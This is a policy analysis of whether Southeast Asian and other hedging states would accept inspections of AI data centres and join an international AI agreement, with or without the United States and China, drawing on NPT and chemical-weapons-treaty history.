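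Managed access, as used at chemical plants, lets an inspector check a building while some of its equipment stays covered. It would help only partly with a computing cluster, where the important activity is all in the data. Hashes and secure computers are the closest equivalent to covering equipment, but they will need years of testing before a cloud company trusts them with model weights. Early inspections should therefore stick to counting chips, reading meters and checking customer lists.

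### Staff and money

Continuous inspection is affordable only at large sites. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, or $1 million a year if each costs $200,000. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.5 billion, so a year of inspection would cost less than 0.1% as much as the chips. For a cluster of 16 chips worth $500,000, it would cost twice as much as the hardware.

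Scher and colleagues propose that governments move small clusters into larger monitored buildings, where the owners could keep using them remotely. Cloud customers already work this way, but a university or ministry that bought its own machines to keep its data at home would object. Random visits to small sites would be cheaper and less intrusive, but easier to cheat.

The cost of inspectors matters less to the host than the rule that operators must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. Verification methods are immature, so an honest data centre could lose its income because inspectors cannot confirm what its chips are doing. A host would be wise to ask for compensation, or at least a time limit on shutdown orders.

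### A regional inspectorate

ASEAN governments could inspect one another's sites in mixed teams, while a global body kept its own right to inspect, as the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina. Governments would find regional inspectors easier to defend at home, and those inspectors could combine customer records from Johor, Singapore and Batam to catch a training run spread across all three.

Southeast Asian hosts have less reason to inspect one another than Brazil and Argentina had, but competing for investment gives them some. Malaysia would want to know that Indonesia was also enforcing the rules that drove customers away from Malaysia. The same rivalry makes it risky to show a neighbour's officials a client list. Singapore probably has the most suitable experts, but Malaysians might dislike being inspected mainly by Singaporeans.

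Such a body could handle routine visits well. But if it worked by consensus, it would judge serious accusations against a member poorly, and it could never check the United States or China. Its members would therefore depend on a global inspectorate for the reassurance they most need.

### What they would probably accept

Registers, metered power data and reports on large customers are the easiest requests, because hosts already need much of this information to keep buying American chips. Governments with experience of the Additional Protocol, such as Indonesia and Singapore, should also accept scheduled visits to agreed sites, modelled on the chemical inspections. Malaysia might agree to the visits but take years to pass the law needed for them.

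Hedging states would find it much harder to accept permanent inspectors from the two great powers or a remote off-switch. No hedging state has agreed to anything comparable for its nuclear industry. If a disaster made AI seem as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe it is, governments might accept far more, as they did with the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq.

### Could South Korea, Singapore and India certify?

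Tran suggests that some of these states could do more than host inspections. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI, so technically capable states with ties to both could certify their systems and mediate between them. Large AI models are opaque even to the people who build them, so outsiders' trust has to rest on audits, certificates and documented procedures, much as drug regulators approve medicines through trials without knowing exactly how each one works.

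Tran's three cases, South Korea, Singapore and India, would each bring something different to an agreement. South Korea is a leading producer of memory chips, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so it could help count chips near the start of the supply chain. Singapore published a governance framework for AI in 2019 and has updated it since, and it hosts data centres of the main American cloud companies. India belongs to American-led technology groups and takes part in the diplomacy of developing countries, so it could make common standards acceptable to more of those countries.

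The weakest point is the certifier's independence. American waivers let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying US equipment to their factories in China, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024. A certifier that either the US or China can punish so easily will hesitate to report a violation. Beijing may also doubt the neutrality of an American ally and of two signatories of Pax Silica.

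The evidence for the argument is also thin. Tran presents three selected cases as an initial exploration and does not claim a full causal theory. The cases show governments gaining influence over principles, standards and exemptions, but none shows a government detecting a hidden training run. A certificate that a company follows good procedures does not reveal whether the company has undeclared chips. Singapore's record is mixed, since the blacklisted company Megaspeed is based there.

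A narrower job would suit the three better. All of them have had laboratories designated by the OPCW to analyse chemical samples, and the OPCW sends a sample to more than one laboratory so that no single country decides the result. An AI agency could do the same with computing records, for instance by having secure computers in Singapore and India separately rerun part of a declared workload. If the results disagreed, inspectors would have reason to return to the site. The laboratories could not detect undeclared sites.

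## Would they join if the United States and China stayed out?

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, as are most of the companies that could supply members with chips and models. An agreement that included neither country would have few developers to restrict and little to offer. The sponsors of the NPT faced a similar problem and overcame it because the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted the treaty. Scholars disagree about how much that cooperation contributed.

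### How two rivals promoted one treaty

The NPT is usually explained either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed their monopoly on everyone else, or as a bargain that most states accepted willingly. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will comply willingly. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if few states have to be coerced.

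The superpowers also have to act together. If one punished a partner for seeking the bomb, the other could win that partner over by offering protection. Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Both superpowers then learned from France's quarrels with NATO and China's with Moscow how troublesome a nuclear ally could be.

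Coe and Vaynman support this with the record of the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. North Korea, for example, joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. Western suppliers had done much the same with South Korea ten years earlier.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts the explanation. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about a West German bomb, and that the superpowers needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He adds that they cooperated only when it suited them. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because India was a counterweight to China. The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it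 needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) goes further, arguing that the Cold War helped states that stayed out of the NPT because they could threaten to turn to the other superpower. In 1995, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States obtained the permanent NPT that the two superpowers together had failed to get in the 1960s. This is a serious objection to the claim that only superpower collusion works. But no rival power was protecting the states that opposed extension in 1995, and Russia also wanted the treaty extended. Both accounts therefore suggest that a state can resist a treaty most easily when another great power will protect it. Hedging states try to keep that protection available.

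Many smaller states did not need to be pressed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hunt writes in *The Nuclear Club* that most developing countries had little prospect of building a bomb and hoped the treaty would restrain stronger neighbours. Developing countries made up two thirds of UN members in 1968, and 55 countries signed on the first day. Hunt's earlier dissertation, *Into the bargain*, calls Soviet-American cooperation "necessary but not sufficient" for the treaty.

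Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. For AI, the motive to collude looks weaker than it was in the 1960s. Neither power has an ally close to overtaking it, so each worries mainly about the other. The United States already polices chip diversion through Southeast Asia, but it does so to keep the chips from China. A serious accident could give the American and Chinese governments a common reason to control third countries, as trouble with France and China gave the United States and the Soviet Union.

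### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By the time Xi visited Washington in late September, officials had held a first bilateral dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In public, Xi urged human control of AI while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

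The visit ended with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November.

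The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of that meeting differ. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

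Nothing reported from these meetings covers testing, inspections or duties for other countries. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Washington had tightened its chip controls days before the summit. Still, a channel for incidents could be a first step, as the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they opened the NPT for signature. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

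In The Jakarta Post, Phar and Li (2026) argued that a hotline would help the United States and China manage crises between them but would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI, and that ASEAN should build its own AI governance.

### The United Nations and Manchester

Two wider efforts would include hedging states from the start. Guterres's call in November for a global framework within a year is the more inclusive of the two, because any UN member could help write it. In July he had also called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. That is close to what hedging governments want.

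The UN process has little time and weak support. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States took part in the first session at working level and used it to promote AI adoption and economic growth.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, although Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement, as Stanciuc reported.

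The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Indonesia, India, Brazil, South Africa, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines and Singapore are not members, so some of Southeast Asia's largest data-centre hosts would need an invitation. The G20 works by consensus and does not normally write treaties, so the compact will probably be a declaration of principles. Hedging states could sign it as easily as they signed the New Delhi declaration.

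### If both powers joined

If Washington and Beijing sponsored the same agreement, a hedging state could sign it without taking sides. If it refused, it could lose both its main supplier of computing power and the obvious replacement. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

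The chemical weapons ban suggests that joint sponsorship by the United States and China would bring in most states, but perhaps not quickly. The two countries ratified the ban on the same day, when nine of ASEAN's present members had yet to join. The last of the nine joined eighteen years later.

Hedging states would also lose bargaining power, because they could no longer use one power's offer to get a better one from the other. The two sponsors might then write rules that suited themselves. Hunt recounts that Chinese premier Zhou Enlai made this complaint about the NPT in the 1960s, accusing its sponsors of trying to "turn non-nuclear countries into their protectorates". India would probably object in the same way to an AI treaty that gave Washington and Beijing special powers. Most Southeast Asian governments would probably join anyway, after pressing for seats on the council and guaranteed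 supplies.

### If only one power led

Only two ASEAN members are known to have joined the American initiative, Pax Silica, and two others have joined the Chinese one, WAICO. Simanjuntak reports that the region sees Pax Silica as a bid for geopolitical weight, and membership as a visible bet on Washington. Jacob Helberg, the official who leads Pax Silica, did not help its appeal by calling digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". The Philippines had less to lose by signing, because in a regional survey that Simanjuntak cites, it was the only ASEAN member where most respondents expected relations with China to worsen.

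Inspections would make the association with one power much stronger. Malaysia's data centres serve American and Chinese customers, and inspectors sent under an American-led agreement would ask for records of Chinese clients. Malaysia would have to choose between its duties under the agreement and its customers at every inspection. A Chinese-led agreement would create the same problem with American companies.

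The NPT is partial evidence that hedging states would join a regime without China. Nine of today's eleven ASEAN members joined the treaty before China did in 1992, although China was the region's largest military power and had denounced it. But China already had nuclear weapons and could offer them little reason to stay out, whereas it could now offer chips and models to states that stayed out of an AI regime. The NPT also had two rival sponsors from the start, the United States and the Soviet Union.

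The United States would be the stronger sponsor because it controls the best chips. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. China's advantage is that governments can download its open models and keep them, whatever happens to diplomatic relations. A Chinese-led treaty might therefore attract signatories easily, but it could not restrain the companies that use most of the world's computing power.

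If one power wanted hedging states to join its agreement, it could ask the UN to host the inspectorate and leave seats open for its rival. Joining would then look less like taking sides, but these states could still lose customers and suppliers from the rival power.

### If neither joined

Amadori and co-authors propose an agreement that middle powers could start by themselves. It aims to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to build it, and that these countries' default strategy is a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty once it has an overwhelming advantage. Middle powers would have no say over whether that superpower avoided a catastrophe first.

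The proposal has no verification system of its own and would use one like the system in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The proposal is meant to pressure other states into joining that system.

| Step | What members would do |
|---|---|
| From the start | Control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services |
| As an outsider's AI research becomes more dangerous | Tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation |
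| In extreme cases | Treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence |

Members would agree in advance which research would trigger each penalty and would impose the penalties together. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population. Amadori and co-authors expect growing membership to increase the disadvantages of staying out until one superpower joins to gain an advantage over the other, which would then face isolation.

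The economic threshold is easy to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of world output at market exchange rates, but they have only about 9% of the world's people. To reach 20% of world population, they would need India, or several very large developing countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh. India and the European Union alone would just meet both thresholds. The coalition therefore depends on hedging states, which gives them considerable power over its terms.

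A regime without the United States and China would get most of its economic leverage from members other than the hedging powers. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials, and South Korea supplies much of the specialised memory. If these three countries withheld their exports, the United States and China would struggle to expand their computing power. But both could still use the chips they already had, and the three exporters rely on American protection or trade. Southeast Asia's chip packaging would be useful but easier to replace.

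### Could hedging states bear the retaliation?

Joining would hurt members even before any retaliation, because they would have to restrict AI services from outside the coalition, which at first would include almost all the best models. Malaysia would limit its citizens' access to American and Chinese AI while asking American and Chinese companies to keep renting its data centres, and many of those companies would leave.

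Sanctions would cost much more. Vietnam's exports to the United States are worth over a quarter of its GDP, and its factories depend on Chinese components, so cutting off trade with either country would cause a severe recession. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Singapore was the only ASEAN member to impose its own sanctions, even though Russia was a minor trading partner for the region.

The self-defence clause would probably deter more governments than the trade measures. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not clearly one. Indonesia declined even to endorse the interception of suspicious ships. Hunt links the NPT and the Security Council resolution that accompanied it to the American justification for the invasion of Iraq, which many non-aligned governments opposed. It is also hard to believe that Malaysia or Brazil would attack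 a data centre in a nuclear-armed state.

Amadori and co-authors anticipate some of these problems. Their agreement would take effect only once it had enough members, so no government would have to confront a superpower alone. They argue that acting together would spread the retaliation and make the penalties predictable, and that diplomacy and economic pressure might be enough if governments adopted the agreement early. They also consider the alternative worse, because a race to superintelligence could end in extinction, permanent domination by one country or a major war.

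The threshold protects the first governments to sign, but a superpower could still punish the most exposed member and offer another a private deal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India showed how attractive such deals can be.

The argument about extinction also depends on governments believing it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely and probably fatal could reasonably accept a recession to prevent it. But the hedging governments that have spoken publicly about AI have mostly asked for access and influence, and Singapore's foreign minister has said it is too late for a halt. The coalition would also have to form early, because Amadori and co-authors concede that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes victory is near. But no ASEAN state ratified the chemical weapons ban in less than three and a half years. Without a frightening accident, few hedging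 states would join in time.

### What a first group could still do

A smaller agreement on testing and incidents would avoid most of these drawbacks. When the obligations are light, hedging states do join treaties that the great powers reject, as most of ASEAN did with the nuclear prohibition treaty.

Members could begin by agreeing on common tests for frontier models. Getting access to the models would be difficult, because nearly all the developers would be in countries outside the group. The United States has shown that companies will cooperate with a government they need. Tanner and colleagues report that its testing centre has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A group that included the European Union could make testing a condition of selling in its market. Singapore or Malaysia could not do this alone, since a developer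 could release its model there later or not at all. Testing as a condition of sale would still miss models that companies used only internally.

Incident reporting would need less cooperation from developers. Data centre operators, hospitals, banks and security agencies in member countries could report serious failures to a shared office, which would warn the others. Members would not have to wait for Washington or Beijing to share what they had learned through their private channel. Governments might hide embarrassing incidents, and companies might fear for their reputations, so the office would have to keep some reports confidential.

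The group could also build an institution for others to join. Latin American governments did something similar with nuclear weapons when they wrote the Treaty of Tlatelolco between March 1965 and February 1967. In May 1968 Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Alfonso García Robles, told the UN that this treaty was "far superior" to the draft NPT and used it to press for changes to the draft. According to *Into the bargain*, the Latin American talks helped states without nuclear weapons get their preferences into the NPT.

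### Would the powers join later?

Great powers have sometimes joined treaties late. France and China stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years, and by the time they joined, it already guaranteed their status as nuclear powers. By 1979, twelve years after the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature, all five nuclear powers had ratified a protocol promising to respect its nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America. None has signed the equivalent protocol for Southeast Asia, where the zone covers more sea and could restrict their submarines. In both regions, what they had to give up seems to have mattered more to them than who wrote the treaty.

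The United States and China would probably find it easier to join later if the first members' tests and reporting forms were good enough for American and Chinese regulators to use unchanged. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that it would also help if most data-centre hosts had already joined. The superpowers were able to enforce the NPT because most states complied willingly, and Washington and Beijing would likewise have few countries left to coerce.

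A superpower that joined late could also undo the group's work. After ten years, it could demand a veto, lighter inspections or a new text, and the founders would find it hard to refuse. They could reduce this risk by publishing the terms for joining at the start, including the number of seats and the inspections every member must accept. They would do better to leave limits on training until both powers were negotiating, because fixing them earlier would give Washington and Beijing a reason to set up their own agreement.
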